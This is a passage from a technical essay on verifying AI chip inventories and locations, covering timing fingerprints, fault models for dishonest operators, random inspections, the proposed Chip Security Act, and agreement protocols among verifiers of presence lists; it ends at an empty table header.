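The method was better at recognising a chip's general type. An H200's processing blocks split into two groups of 66, with a delay of 31 cycles for reads between groups. A B200, which joins two pieces of silicon in one package, split into two groups of 74, with a delay of 30 cycles. The older V100 showed no such division. An operator who rented out a V100 as a B200 would have trouble passing the test without faking the measurements.

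Alpay and Alpay also checked location by timing messages between the B200 and 168 measurement points around the world. This placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. For the V100, the margin was 270 kilometres. A host can add delay to its replies but can't make signals travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that something is nearby, though not necessarily the right chip, because a host could forward the challenge to a machine elsewhere.

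They argue that the fingerprint closes this gap, since the other machine's chip would have a different pattern of delays. That holds if the measurements come from the chip that answers. But the certificate's published formula includes neither a nonce nor a signature from the chip, so a dishonest host that has recorded the right fingerprint could perhaps send the recording from somewhere else. The hashes show that nobody has changed the data since the program made the certificate, but not that a particular chip produced the data. The risk is smaller for a customer who runs the program personally than for a government that receives a finished certificate from the operator.

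Timing could still let a verifier recognise chips that have no certified key, such as the 20 unregistered chips in the earlier example of a building with 120. Somebody would first have to measure each chip to get a fingerprint for comparison. Alpay and Alpay concede that a host with physical control can cut the power or refuse to run the test, so an operator could hide those 20 chips by never letting anyone measure them.

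## Choosing a fault model when the operator may be the adversary

A fault model is a set of assumptions about how the parts of a system may go wrong, usually with a limit on how many can do so at once. A protocol's guarantees hold only while these assumptions are true. Most fault models come from people who were protecting their own machines. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that people who hold AI chips may have strong reasons to give false information about them. A verifier therefore needs a fault model whose assumptions remain true when the cluster's operator is cheating.

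### Broken chips and wrong arithmetic

The crash model fits an honest operator fairly well. If nobody withholds answers, a chip that stays silent past a generous deadline has failed or lost its connection, and the verifier mainly needs to know how many such failures to expect. But the model leaves out a working chip whose answers somebody is blocking. A verifier who relied on it would record c100 as dead and stop looking.

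Honest clusters also have faults that aren't crashes. In silent data corruption, a chip keeps running but computes a wrong result and reports no error. In 2021, Dixit and colleagues at Meta described a processor core that computed 1.1 to the power 53, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156. A program that used this core to calculate file sizes treated some files as empty and left them out of its output. Meta attributed 6 of the 419 unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 training run to silent data corruption.

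A host that compiled a presence list could lose an entry in the same way. If the error happened inside an attestation engine during signing, it would almost certainly produce an invalid signature, so a healthy-looking chip would fail its check. An error before signing would produce a valid signature on a wrong report, because the signature doesn't show that the engine computed the contents correctly.

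Repeating the challenge would probably help distinguish a defective chip from a forged one. Defective cores often give wrong results only on particular inputs, and a new nonce changes the input. A chip that usually gives valid answers but occasionally gives an invalid one is more likely to be defective than forged. If the same chip votes on a list, though, the protocol has to count it as Byzantine, since it may send anything. Its arithmetic errors then count toward the fault limit just as deliberately false messages would.

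### One owner for every chip

The Byzantine model covers chips that send false information, as long as there are at most f of them. When one operator owns every chip, it is hard to choose a safe f, even if cheating is unlikely.

Suppose each of 100 chips has a 1% probability of being corrupt, independently of the others. The probability that 34 or more are corrupt, exceeding a limit of 33, is about 3 × 10⁻⁴². Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the operator cheats by altering all 100 hosts. The average number of corrupt chips is still one, but the probability of exceeding the limit is now 1%, and it stays at 1% for any limit f below 100.

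One refinement is to distinguish between kinds of fault. Thambidurai and Park did this in 1988 in *Interactive Consistency with Multiple Failure Modes*. A benign fault is obvious to every member, as when a chip is completely dead. A member with a symmetric fault gives everyone the same wrong value. A member with an asymmetric fault gives different members different values. If there are b benign, s symmetric and a asymmetric faults, their algorithm for synchronous systems without signatures needs

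n > 3a + 2s + b

A dead chip only removes its own vote. A chip that lies consistently also cancels an honest vote, and an equivocating chip costs three, as it does in the ordinary limit. With 40 dead chips and 10 consistent liars, a group of 100 can therefore withstand 13 equivocators, because 39 + 20 + 40 is 99. That is 63 faulty chips in all, compared with 33 if the designer has to assume the worst of each one. (The published algorithm had a flaw. Lincoln and Rushby found it in 1993 and gave a corrected version with a computer-checked proof.)

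Mixed fault models suit a cluster with many burnt-out chips and few that send false messages, but the designer has to know roughly how many of each to expect. A dishonest operator can change these numbers at will. It can make a healthy chip look dead by disconnecting it, or make it look like an equivocator by delivering its message to only half of the other chips.

### A flaw in a whole generation of chips

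A fault model can also specify which members might be corrupt together. Hirt and Maurer introduced adversary structures for this purpose in 1997, in their work on secure multi-party computation, where several parties compute a joint result without revealing their data to one another. An adversary structure is a list of sets of members, and the assumption is that all the corrupt members belong to a single set on the list.

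Hirt and Maurer showed that, without cryptographic assumptions, the parties can withstand members who actively cheat if and only if no three sets on the list of possible cheaters together cover every member. Byzantine agreement without signatures has the same condition. The ordinary limit, that fewer than a third of the members may be faulty, is a special case. If up to 33 members may be faulty, the condition fails for a group of 99, because three sets of 33 can cover everyone, but holds for a group of 100, because at least one member is always left uncovered.

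This helps when a flaw breaks every chip of one generation, a risk that a simple count handles badly. Suppose a cluster has 40 chips of one generation, 35 of another and 25 of a third, and any one generation may be flawed. The structure then contains three sets, one for each generation. Together they cover all 100 chips, so the condition fails, as it does for three generals when one of them may be a traitor.

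With four generations of 25 chips, the condition holds because any three sets leave 25 chips uncovered. The condition doesn't depend on the generations' sizes, so generations of 70, 10, 10 and 10 would also satisfy it, even though a flaw in the largest would corrupt 70 chips at once.

The sizes of the generations start to matter if up to k other chips can be corrupt in addition to a whole generation. Three sets can then cover three generations and 3k chips of the fourth. Agreement remains possible up to k = 8 with four generations of 25 chips, but only up to k = 3 with generations of 70, 10, 10 and 10.

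Few companies would buy four generations of chips just to meet a theorem's conditions. The bigger problem is that the operator controls every host. If the chips' hosts supply the votes, a realistic adversary structure has to include the set of all 100 members, which covers the group by itself. Adversary structures are more useful for parts that are harder for the operator to control, such as the attestation engines.

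### A model in layers

Since the operator's power differs from one part of the machine to another, a fault model for attestation should treat the parts separately. Three layers seem to be enough:

1. The operator fully controls the hosts and the network. It can alter, delay, copy or block anything that passes through them.
2. An attestation engine follows its specification unless somebody physically compromises that particular chip, which costs time and money.
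3. The verifier either trusts the manufacturer's keys or doesn't.

NVIDIA's threat model for the H100 draws a similar line between the host and the chip. As Gu and colleagues describe it, an attacker may control the host's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor, read and alter traffic on the way to the GPU, change the GPU's settings and try to load modified firmware. The model excludes an attacker who opens the chip's package and probes the connections inside, on the grounds that this is highly impractical. Outsiders can't fully check the components on the trusted side. For example, NVIDIA's patents and one of its presentations differ on which of the chip's processors produces attestation reports.

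Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a customer renting a GPU from a reputable cloud company, but it is a weak assumption when the suspected attacker runs the data center. Researchers reported in 2025 that they had extracted attestation keys from confidential-computing hardware through physical access. With a chip's key, an operator could move the chip elsewhere and have another computer answer in its place, and the verifier would still record the chip as present.

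Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, address this risk by identifying chips from hardware fingerprints instead of stored keys. Their method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs, but only in small-scale tests. Like the timing fingerprints of Alpay and Alpay, it still needs to be tested on thousands of chips of the same model.

The third layer covers the manufacturer's powers to certify the chips' identity keys, sign their firmware and publish the hashes that verifiers accept as good. Someone who stole only the certifying key could certify chips that don't exist. A verifier that already had a complete register of identity keys could reject these fake chips, and the thief couldn't impersonate the registered ones without their secret keys. A dishonest manufacturer is a greater danger, since it might have kept copies of those secret keys or might sign firmware that makes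 false reports. A government that distrusts the manufacturer's government may well worry about this.

The table shows what a verifier can conclude when 97 of 100 registered chips give valid, fresh answers, assuming another test has tied the answers to the cluster.

| Attestation engines | Manufacturer's keys | What a valid answer shows | Chips that were certainly present |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intact | Trusted | The chip was running | 97 |
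| Up to 5 compromised | Trusted | The chip was running, or somebody has its key | At least 92 |
| All intact | Not trusted | Somebody holds a key that appears on the register | 97 if only the certifying key leaked, after the register was complete. Otherwise there is no minimum. |
| Up to 5 compromised | Not trusted | The same | At least 92 on the same condition. Otherwise there is no minimum. |

In every row, the three missing chips could still be hidden, broken or gone, so better engines and more trustworthy keys don't make the list complete. In all four cases, anything the host adds to a report, such as the name of the cluster or job, is also only a claim by the operator.

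Under this model, a cheating operator would probably block a chip's answers before trying to extract its key. Blocking takes almost no effort, whereas extraction is expensive and may leave traces. As long as failing to answer has no consequences, an operator who wants to hide a chip has little reason to open it to extract the key.

### Members that follow their interests

The classical models ignore motives and assume that a corrupt member does whatever harm it can. In 2005, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues proposed the BAR (Byzantine, altruistic and rational) model, which takes motives into account. Altruistic members follow the protocol even when it is against their interest. Rational members follow it unless they can do better by deviating. Byzantine members may do anything for any reason. The researchers built a shared backup service on this model, in which following the rules was the best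 strategy for any member that wanted to store its own data using few resources.

BAR was designed for services whose machines belong to many people, and it classes colluding members as Byzantine. It might fit a cluster shared by several competing companies. In a cluster with a single operator, the chips have no separate interests and the operator can coordinate all of them. The only rational player to consider is then the operator, and the question is what it would gain from cheating and what it would lose if caught.

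Cryptographers call a party like this a covert adversary, which Aumann and Lindell defined in 2007 as one that is willing to cheat, but not if it is likely to be caught. A protocol against covert adversaries can allow some cheating to succeed, but it must ensure that the honest parties detect any attempt with at least some fixed probability, which Aumann and Lindell call the deterrence factor.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* applies similar reasoning to chips. It distinguishes between commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. It argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, rather than impossible. A company that could lose its export licences probably behaves like a covert adversary. A government that has decided to leave an agreement may not care whether anyone notices, so a low deterrence factor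 that would stop the company might not stop the government.

Detection is much more useful if it produces proof. PeerReview, a 2007 system by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, keeps a tamper-evident log of every message a machine sends and receives. Other machines, called witnesses, replay the log to check that the machine followed its program. They class it as exposed if they have proof that it did not, suspected if it has failed to answer a request, and trusted otherwise. A correct machine can never be exposed, and it can clear itself of suspicion by answering.

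If an attestation engine signed two contradictory statements for the same period, anyone could expose the chip by checking both signatures. A chip that doesn't answer can only be suspected, however long it stays silent. An operator who hides chips by blocking their answers therefore leaves no proof, and the deterrence factor for that kind of cheating is zero unless someone goes to look.

### Opening chips at random

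Suppose an operator has tampered with 5 of 100 chips, and inspectors open 20 that they choose at random. The probability that they miss all five is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

so they find at least one with a probability of about 68%. Three separate inspections a year would raise this to about 97% if the same five chips stayed in the cluster. To get above 95% in a single visit, the inspectors would have to open 45 chips, which is a lot if a chip doesn't survive being opened.

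These figures apply only if inspectors always recognise tampering. If they notice it only half the time, the probability for 20 chips falls from 68% to about 41%.

Random inspection works much better against large-scale cheating than against small-scale cheating. If 5,000 chips (5%) in a cluster of 100,000 are compromised, opening 20 at random gives a 64% chance of finding at least one. If only five are compromised, the chance falls to 0.1%, and inspectors would need to open about 20,000 chips to raise it to 67%.

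A larger fine can partly make up for a low probability of detection. If an operator gains G by tampering and pays a fine F when caught, tampering stops being worthwhile once F times the probability of detection exceeds G. At a 68% chance of detection, the fine has to be about one and a half times the gain. At 0.1%, it has to be a thousand times the gain, which no court is likely to impose.

Inspectors can also choose which silent chips to visit. Suppose that about 420 of the 650 silent chips in the earlier 100,000-chip example were hidden and the rest had failed. If the inspectors picked five silent chips at random, the probability that all five were honest failures would be about half of 1%. Five visits would therefore almost certainly reveal that chips had been hidden, which counting the silent chips cannot show.

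An operator could plausibly pass off a non-working replica, like those in the Super Micro indictment, as a broken chip. Finding a working chip on the list of failures wouldn't prove cheating, because one bad GPU or cable can stop a whole server of healthy GPUs from responding. The inspectors would need a way to identify a chip that can't sign anything, perhaps from marks on the silicon, and to arrive before the operator could prepare.

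Power readings are little help at this scale. A working hidden chip draws power, unlike a dead one, but 420 H100s at their maximum of 700 watts each would use 294 kilowatts, about 0.4% of the 70 megawatts the full 100,000 would use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes power readings as good enough for detecting large clusters, but notes that no published study has measured how often they give false alarms.

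### When the law requires an answer

A legal duty to answer wouldn't help a verifier work out why c100 is silent, but it would make the reason less important. Failing to answer would itself be a breach, and the operator would have to explain it.

Such a duty has to allow for genuine failures. Suppose the law lets 0.65% of the chips in a cluster be silent at any moment, which covers the higher of Meta's failure rates if repairs take one day. An operator whose equipment fails at the lower rate could hide about 420 of 100,000 chips indefinitely without breaking the rule. A rule that only required every chip to answer at least once a week would be worse, because the operator could bring each chip back for one answer every seven days and hide it the rest of the time. A workable duty probably needs both limits, and an obligation to produce any chip that misses its weekly answer.

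Penalising silence also gives operators more reason to extract chips' keys. An operator who would be penalised for blocking c100's answers could instead open the chip, take its key and keep answering in its name. Random inspections would therefore matter more once the law required answers, and inspectors would have to examine chips that answer as well as those that don't.

American law doesn't yet impose a duty of this kind for chips in use abroad, but the Chip Security Act would create a related one. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) explains that the March 2026 version would have the Bureau of Industry and Security require exporters to use security mechanisms for advanced AI chips, which could be on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. A legal attestation is a formal statement by a company, not a signature produced by a chip. Some companies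 that make, sell or transfer chips without needing a licence would also have to give the Commerce Department information on request.

If the Commerce Department chose location trackers that reply to a signal, a missing reply could count as a warning under the Act. If it chose audits or companies' statements, nobody would be sending the chips signals, so there would be no missing reply to notice. The duty to provide information would fall on companies, so an exporter could answer every question truthfully while a customer abroad kept a chip from replying.

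The Act wouldn't require a silent chip to stop working either. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by supporters of the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill doesn't require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

The inspections in the bill also fall short of random ones. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the on-site audits in the March text are "periodic", so they needn't come at short notice, and that operators with warning can move things before the auditors arrive. The March text also gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The Budget Office expects the Bureau's extra work to require ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. Ten people couldn't open many chips, so exporters or outside auditors would presumably have to do most of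 the inspecting.

By 4 December 2026 the Act was close to passing but was not law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42–0, according to The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering location trackers for some chips, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. That day the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, publicly backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to add them to the defence bill, and that congressional leaders were about to release the text. The final wording may differ from the version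 the committee passed in March.

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined how such a law could work. Its report, *Tracking AI Chips*, recommends a central system that sends signals to chips from servers at known places and uses the reply times to estimate how far away the chips are, with physical inspections to follow up on leads. CSET's researchers compared this system with other methods, including inventory software and inspections by mail or video, and judged it the most robust way to check locations remotely. They expect it to improve enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but also think the system's significant shortcomings have received too little attention in the debate.

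Treating the results as leads fits the layered model well, because a missing reply is weak evidence but a good reason to visit. CSET also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be and reporting when it isn't there, even after the chip has changed owners several times. Otherwise, each former owner could say that someone else was now responsible for a chip that didn't reply. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET would have a certified third party run the servers, so that the operator wouldn't be recording its own chips' failures to reply.

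On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Those companies will no longer be free to leave 100 of 1,000 servers out of the inventory. But NVIDIA also wants to keep them as customers, and the requirement doesn't cover other kinds of operators. The software also still runs on the operator's hosts.

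A more drastic proposal would make a chip's operation depend on answering a verifier. According to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a member of the House and a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. If chips had to renew such a licence regularly by answering a verifier, an operator who blocked c100's answers would soon find that the chip stopped working. The verifier would then not need to know whether c100 was hidden or broken. But this relies on the lock inside the chip. An operator who found a way to open the lock could run the chip without a licence while the verifier took its silence as a sign that it had stopped working.

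## When several verifiers must agree on one presence list

If everyone who needs a presence list trusts the same verifier, they don't need a consensus protocol. In the agreement theorems, this is the case with one verifier (n = 1) and no faulty ones (f = 0). The verifier sends the chips a nonce, collects signed reports until a deadline it chooses, and publishes a signed list of the chips that answered. The list may be incomplete, but it is the same for everyone because one party decides what goes on it.

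The difficulties start when the parties trust different verifiers. Suppose verifiers A, B and C challenge a cluster of 100 chips at noon and accept answers until 12:05. The operator delivers chip c17's report to A and blocks the copies meant for B and C. A can fix this by forwarding the report to B and C, which don't have to trust A because they can check the chip's signature, the manufacturer's certificates and the nonce themselves.

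This works only if all three verifiers use the same nonce. If A had sent c17 its own nonce, B couldn't tell whether A had issued it at noon or the week before. Even a shared nonce proves only that c17 signed the report after the verifiers issued the nonce. If A forwards the report at 12:30, B can infer that c17 signed it between noon and 12:30, but must trust A's claim that it arrived by 12:05.

### Lists that only grow

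In the earlier example with 100 chips, A had reports from 98 chips (including c99), B from 97, and C from 98 (including c100). If they send one another their reports and each takes the union, all three end up with the same 99 chips, missing only the burnt-out c98.

The union of the verifiers' lists doesn't depend on the order of messages or on whether any are duplicated. A dishonest verifier can withhold reports but can't add a chip that never signed one. The honest verifiers' lists converge as long as those verifiers can eventually reach one another, however many others are dishonest. This doesn't require a leader, a vote or a limit on message delays.

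But no verifier ever knows that the exchange is over. Later messages can't change the fact that c17 has answered, but the next one may show that c100, missing so far, has answered too. To publish a complete list, and so declare the remaining chips absent, the verifiers have to close the list, which means that they all stop accepting reports and end up with the same set.

### Closing a list is as hard as consensus

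The closest theorem comes from research on access control. *The Synchronization Power (Consensus Number) of Access-Control Objects* (Frey, Gestin and Raynal, 2023) compares allow lists, where users prove that they are on the list, with deny lists, where they prove that they are not. It measures difficulty by the consensus number, the largest number of parties that can solve consensus using such lists and ordinary shared memory. An allow list has consensus number 1, so the parties can build one without consensus, while a deny list that k parties can check has consensus number k.

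Frey and colleagues attribute the whole difference to one requirement, anti-flickering, which means that once one check has found an item on the deny list, every later check must find it there. A deny list needs this because a revoked user who briefly regains access might do harm. An allow list can do without it, since a user who briefly loses access does no harm.

Closing a presence list has the same requirement, because nobody may add to the list once one verifier has found it closed. The same proof also applies. Suppose verifiers A, B and C had a way to close lists and needed to agree on 0 or 1. Each tries to add an entry with its own name and preferred number, then asks for the list to be closed and waits until it is. All three then read the same entries, and there is at least one, because nobody asks to close the list before trying to add an entry. They reach consensus by adopting the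 number beside the name that comes first alphabetically.

The 1985 result of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson therefore also applies to closing a presence list. If message delays are unbounded and one party may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the list will close.

The same division applies to payments. Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2019), in *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency*, proved that a currency can prevent double spending without putting all transfers in a single order. Bitcoin uses such an order, and many people had assumed it was necessary. If every account has one owner, the owner decides the order of its own payments and everyone else only checks them, so the consensus number is 1.

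Their version for dishonest participants uses secure broadcast, which delivers each sender's messages to all honest participants in the same order. A dishonest owner can't spend the same money twice, though its own payments may get stuck. In early tests with up to 100 participants, this system processed 1.5 to 6 times as many payments as one based on consensus. *The Consensus Number of Untraceable Cryptocurrencies* (Cachin, Lehnherr and colleagues, 2026) names Sui and Zef as systems that process separate accounts without a global order.

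Accounts with several owners are harder. Suppose two people share an account that holds 4 coins. The first tries to withdraw 3 and the second tries to withdraw 2. Only one withdrawal can succeed, leaving 1 coin if the first person's succeeds and 2 if the second's does. Both can read the balance, so they can use it to agree on one of the two people. Guerraoui and colleagues use this method to show that an account with k owners has consensus number k.

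A chip is like an account with one owner, because only its attestation engine can sign its reports. Marking the chip absent is more like withdrawing from a shared account. For example, one verifier may try to mark chip c17 absent while another tries to enter c17's report, and only one of them can succeed.

### Lists that fit inside one another

Lattice agreement falls between taking unions and closing the list. Each party starts with a set and must output a set that includes it. Of any two outputs, one must contain the other. One verifier could output 98 chips and another the same 98 plus one more, but A couldn't list c99 without c100 if C listed c100 without c99.

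Kuznetsov and Tonkikh (2020), in *Asynchronous Reconfiguration with Byzantine Failures*, describe a protocol for this that requires each value to carry a proof of its validity, as a chip's signature does for a report. Leaving out the part that deals with changes of membership, it would work as follows with four verifiers, of which one may be dishonest:

1. A sends its reports to all four verifiers, itself included.
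2. Each verifier adds any reports it didn't have and returns everything it now has.
3. If A learns of a new chip, it adds the chip and starts again.
4. A finishes when three verifiers have returned exactly the set it sent.

Suppose A finishes with c99 but without c100, and C, which started with c100, also finishes. The three verifiers that confirmed A's set and the three that confirmed C's share at least two members, so at least one shared member is honest. That verifier had not received c100 when it answered A, so it answered C later, when it already had c99. C's list therefore contains both chips.

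The protocol is certain to finish only if there are finitely many valid inputs. A register of known chips ensures this, because A restarts only when it learns of a new chip, which can happen at most 100 times in a cluster of 100 chips.

Lattice agreement doesn't need a bound on delays. Tolerating f faulty parties requires more than 2f parties in total if the faulty ones can only crash, and more than 3f if they can lie. Lattice agreement can also be faster than consensus. According to *Byzantine Lattice Agreement in Synchronous Systems* (2019), a synchronous system with up to f crashes needs f + 1 rounds for consensus but only about log f for lattice agreement. With up to 32 crashes, that is 33 rounds versus about five.

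*Asynchronous Byzantine Lattice Agreement with Logarithmic Response Time and Optimal Resilience* (Attiya, Kolegain and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that takes logarithmic time without using signatures, even when some parties lie and message delays have no bound. Without signatures, the f dishonest parties can add up to f invented elements to the results. In a presence list, the chips' own signatures prevent this.

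Nested lists rule out conflicts in which each verifier's list contains a chip that the other's lacks. When two honest verifiers' lists differ, the shorter one is out of date. But neither verifier can yet declare a chip absent, because a longer list may still appear.

### Changing the members without agreeing on them

DynaStore, first published in 2009, showed that storage systems whose machines come and go don't need consensus. Earlier systems of this kind relied on an agreed sequence of views, and many researchers had concluded that consensus was necessary. *Dynamic Atomic Storage without Consensus* (Aguilera, Keidar and colleagues, 2011) describes how DynaStore stores proposed changes with each view. A machine that looks up the proposals gets a set that includes the first one, but can't tell which one that is.

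Following the first proposal from each view gives a single official sequence of views. No machine ever learns this sequence, so machines follow every branch they find and read and write data in all of them. If one user asks to add p1 and remove p2 while another asks to add p3, the system ends up with all three changes.

DynaStore tolerates only crashes. The crashed machines, together with those awaiting removal, must be a minority of the current view and of every pending one. The number of membership changes must also be finite. Spiegelman and Keidar's *On Liveness of Dynamic Storage* proves that if changes never stop, no asynchronous storage system of this kind can guarantee progress, even if at most one machine can fail and administrators switch off machines only after removing them.

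Aguilera and colleagues explain that DynaStore doesn't contradict the impossibility of group membership, because its users see only the stored data and never its views. Verifiers can't use the same approach, because the view is what they want to publish.

Kuznetsov and Tonkikh extended the approach to machines and users that lie. Their system represents a configuration as a set of authorized changes, such as "add p1" and "remove p2", and combines configurations by taking their union. It tolerates faults in fewer than a third of the machines in any configuration that is still in use or that could be formed by combining changes proposed at the same time. The number of changes must again be finite.

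Removals fit into a union here because somebody has signed them. Verifiers could treat some departures the same way. If an inspector signs a statement that c98 was destroyed, the verifiers can pass it around like an attestation report. They have no such statement for a chip that just stopped responding.

Their system also protects against machines that an attacker corrupts after they retire. A user who has been offline for a long time might contact the old machines and get false answers. Each machine therefore signs with a different key in each configuration and deletes the old key when the configuration changes. Verifiers could likewise use a new key for every period and delete the old one. An attacker who took over all of them in June could not then sign a second presence list for March.

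### Closing the list in two rounds

If messages between the verifiers arrive within a known time, the verifiers can use Dolev and Strong's protocol to agree on a final list. Suppose at most one of A, B and C is dishonest. Then f is 1 and the protocol takes two rounds, here of one minute each. The verifiers can apply the protocol's rule to each chip separately. In round r, a verifier accepts an entry only if it arrives with a valid report from the chip and the signatures of r different verifiers.

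If A is honest, c17's entry spreads like this:

1. At 12:05, A has c17's report and the other two don't. A signs an entry that c17 answered the noon challenge.
2. In round 1, A sends the entry and the report to B and C. They arrive by 12:06 with one verifier's signature, so B and C accept them.
3. In round 2, B adds its signature and sends the entry to A and C. C does the same for A and B. Nobody learns anything new.
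4. At 12:07, all three close the list with c17 on it, and each signs the result.

Now suppose A is dishonest and sends the entry only to B in round 1. B accepts it, adds its signature and sends it to C in round 2. C receives it with the two required signatures, so B and C both list c17.

If A waits until round 2 to send the entry to B, the entry has only A's signature, so B rejects it and neither B nor C lists c17. B and C then agree on an incomplete list, even though B has a genuine report from c17. B can publish the report as a late addition, but the closed list does not change.

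Unlike the general protocol, this version needs no default result, because the only thing a verifier can sign about c17 is that c17 answered. Each verifier can also send all its entries to each of the others in a single message. Closing the list then takes at most six messages per round, or twelve in all, whatever the size of the cluster.

Someone who reads the list later should require two of the three signatures, so that at least one comes from an honest verifier.

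The bound on delays is easier to defend here than inside the cluster. Chips must use the operator's network, but verifiers can use internet connections from several providers, leased lines or, as a last resort, a telephone call. They can also make the rounds much longer than any likely delay, since a presence list is rarely urgent.

However, longer rounds give a cheating operator more time. If A is working with the operator, A can enter a report that c17 signed after 12:05, as long as the entry reaches B or C before round 1 ends. The operator therefore gains extra time to bring c17 back from another job, up to a minute with one-minute rounds and up to a day with one-day rounds.

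### How many verifiers are enough

Three verifiers are not enough if messages can take longer than the assumed bound. Suppose A is dishonest and sends c17's entry only to B in round 1, and B's message to C takes three minutes instead of one. B then closes a list that includes c17, while C closes one that omits it. A can sign both lists, so each has two signatures and looks official.

With four verifiers and a rule that a list needs three signatures, this can't happen, because an honest verifier would have had to sign both lists. Four is also the minimum for one liar under partial synchrony. Two liars require seven verifiers, and three require ten. (Trusted counters would reduce these numbers to three, five and seven.)

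But four verifiers that can't rely on a deadline may produce a less complete list. They must be able to finish when one of them is silent, so they may close the list with input from only three. If only A has c17's report, the other three could finish without it, even if all four are honest and A is just slow. A report is safe once two honest verifiers have it, because any three of the four include at least one of those two. The verifiers should therefore exchange reports for as long as they can before they start closing the list.

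The verifiers must also be independent. If three governments supply all the members of a committee, and any one government might order its members to lie, no committee is large enough under partial synchrony. Three governments with 30 verifiers each are in the same position as three single generals, so a fourth government would have to take part.

### Two rival states

An agreement between two rival powers may have only two verifiers that matter, U and V, one for each state. If one signature makes a list official, each state can publish its own list, and if both signatures are required, either state can block it. Neither state can outvote the other, and adding more inspectors from the same two states doesn't change this.

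Many entries will cause no dispute. If U holds c17's report, V can't credibly deny that c17 signed the nonce, unless someone may have extracted the chip's key. The verifiers will disagree about chips whose reports are missing or late.

Suppose V's state operates the cluster. V declares that it delivered c17's report at 12:04. U declares that the report arrived at 12:20, when c17 could already have returned from an undeclared job. Both sign their statements, and both can produce the report. An outsider sees the same statements and the same report whether V was late or U is lying. The signed statements show which chip and which quarter of an hour the two states disagree about, but not which state is right.

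V could ask U to sign a receipt for every report. A receipt from 12:04 would settle the matter in V's favour. But without a receipt, the outsider again can't tell whether U refused to sign one or V sent nothing.

A third verifier, N, would help more. If messages among U, V and N arrive within a known time and at most one of the three is dishonest, they can close the list in two rounds as before. The states don't have to trust N completely, because U and V outnumber a dishonest N if they are both honest. The danger is that N secretly cooperates with U or V.

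U should not let its rival V choose the nonce alone, because V's chips could have signed it the day before. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses a coin-flip protocol to produce random numbers for network equipment, and U and V could use the same method. Each side chooses a random number and sends a commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it. Once both have committed, they reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit. The result is unpredictable if at least one side chose at random.

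The commitments prevent V from waiting for U's number and then choosing its own so that the two combine into yesterday's nonce. V can still refuse to reveal its number, but U will notice.

### What rival states would have to trust together

Researchers have proposed several ways for rival states to check each other's AI work. None is mainly about presence lists, but they divide the work of verification differently, which affects how a list could be closed.

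In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out that there may be no party that every state would trust to look deeply into its AI programme. Their proposal, flexHEG, puts a "guarantee processor" on each accelerator to check the work against agreed rules. The states would have to trust the processor's design and its protective enclosure, so the design would be open to inspection and the enclosure would at least show signs of any tampering. In a companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) treat international trust in the devices as a prerequisite for using them in agreements between states.

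FlexHEG still needs a committee, because its processors accept new rules only if enough previously named parties approve them. If two states both had to approve, neither could change the rules alone, but either could block every change. Even if manufacturers built FlexHEG into new accelerators, Petrie and Aarne estimate that these would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

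In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) consider agreements in which each state both proves its own compliance and checks the other's. One of their schemes puts special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and sends sensitive calculations to a separate data centre that both states have verified. If the states agreed to trust that data centre with presence lists too, it could act as a single verifier and close the lists without a vote. The researchers judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. They also assume that developers will be able to train large models across several sites with little loss of efficiency. In that case, states would need lists for small data centres as well as large ones.

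In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend up to six largely independent sources of evidence: chip security features, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The states would vet the taps together and run the analysis on small clusters that both had physically secured.

No protocol can reveal a chip that never answers, but whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might. Their evidence is harder to pass from one verifier to another than a signed report. Verifier B can check a chip's signature without trusting verifier A, but if A's evidence is an intelligence source, B has to trust A's account of it. Baker and colleagues note that intelligence findings are harder for other parties to verify.

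Another suggestion is that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a violation in itself. If two states treated refusal as a violation in itself, they wouldn't have to agree on why c17 was silent, but they could still disagree about whether its report had arrived.

The proposal to fingerprint a cluster's traffic goes furthest in avoiding shared trust. Equipment at the edge of the data centre hashes everything that enters or leaves. Passive optical splitters divide the light in a fibre so that each side can use its own devices to check the other's equipment, without trusting a processor that the other supplied. Both sides still have to trust that the traffic has no other way out, which requires physical monitoring of the site.

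| Proposal | Who does the checking | What both states have to trust |
|---|---|---|
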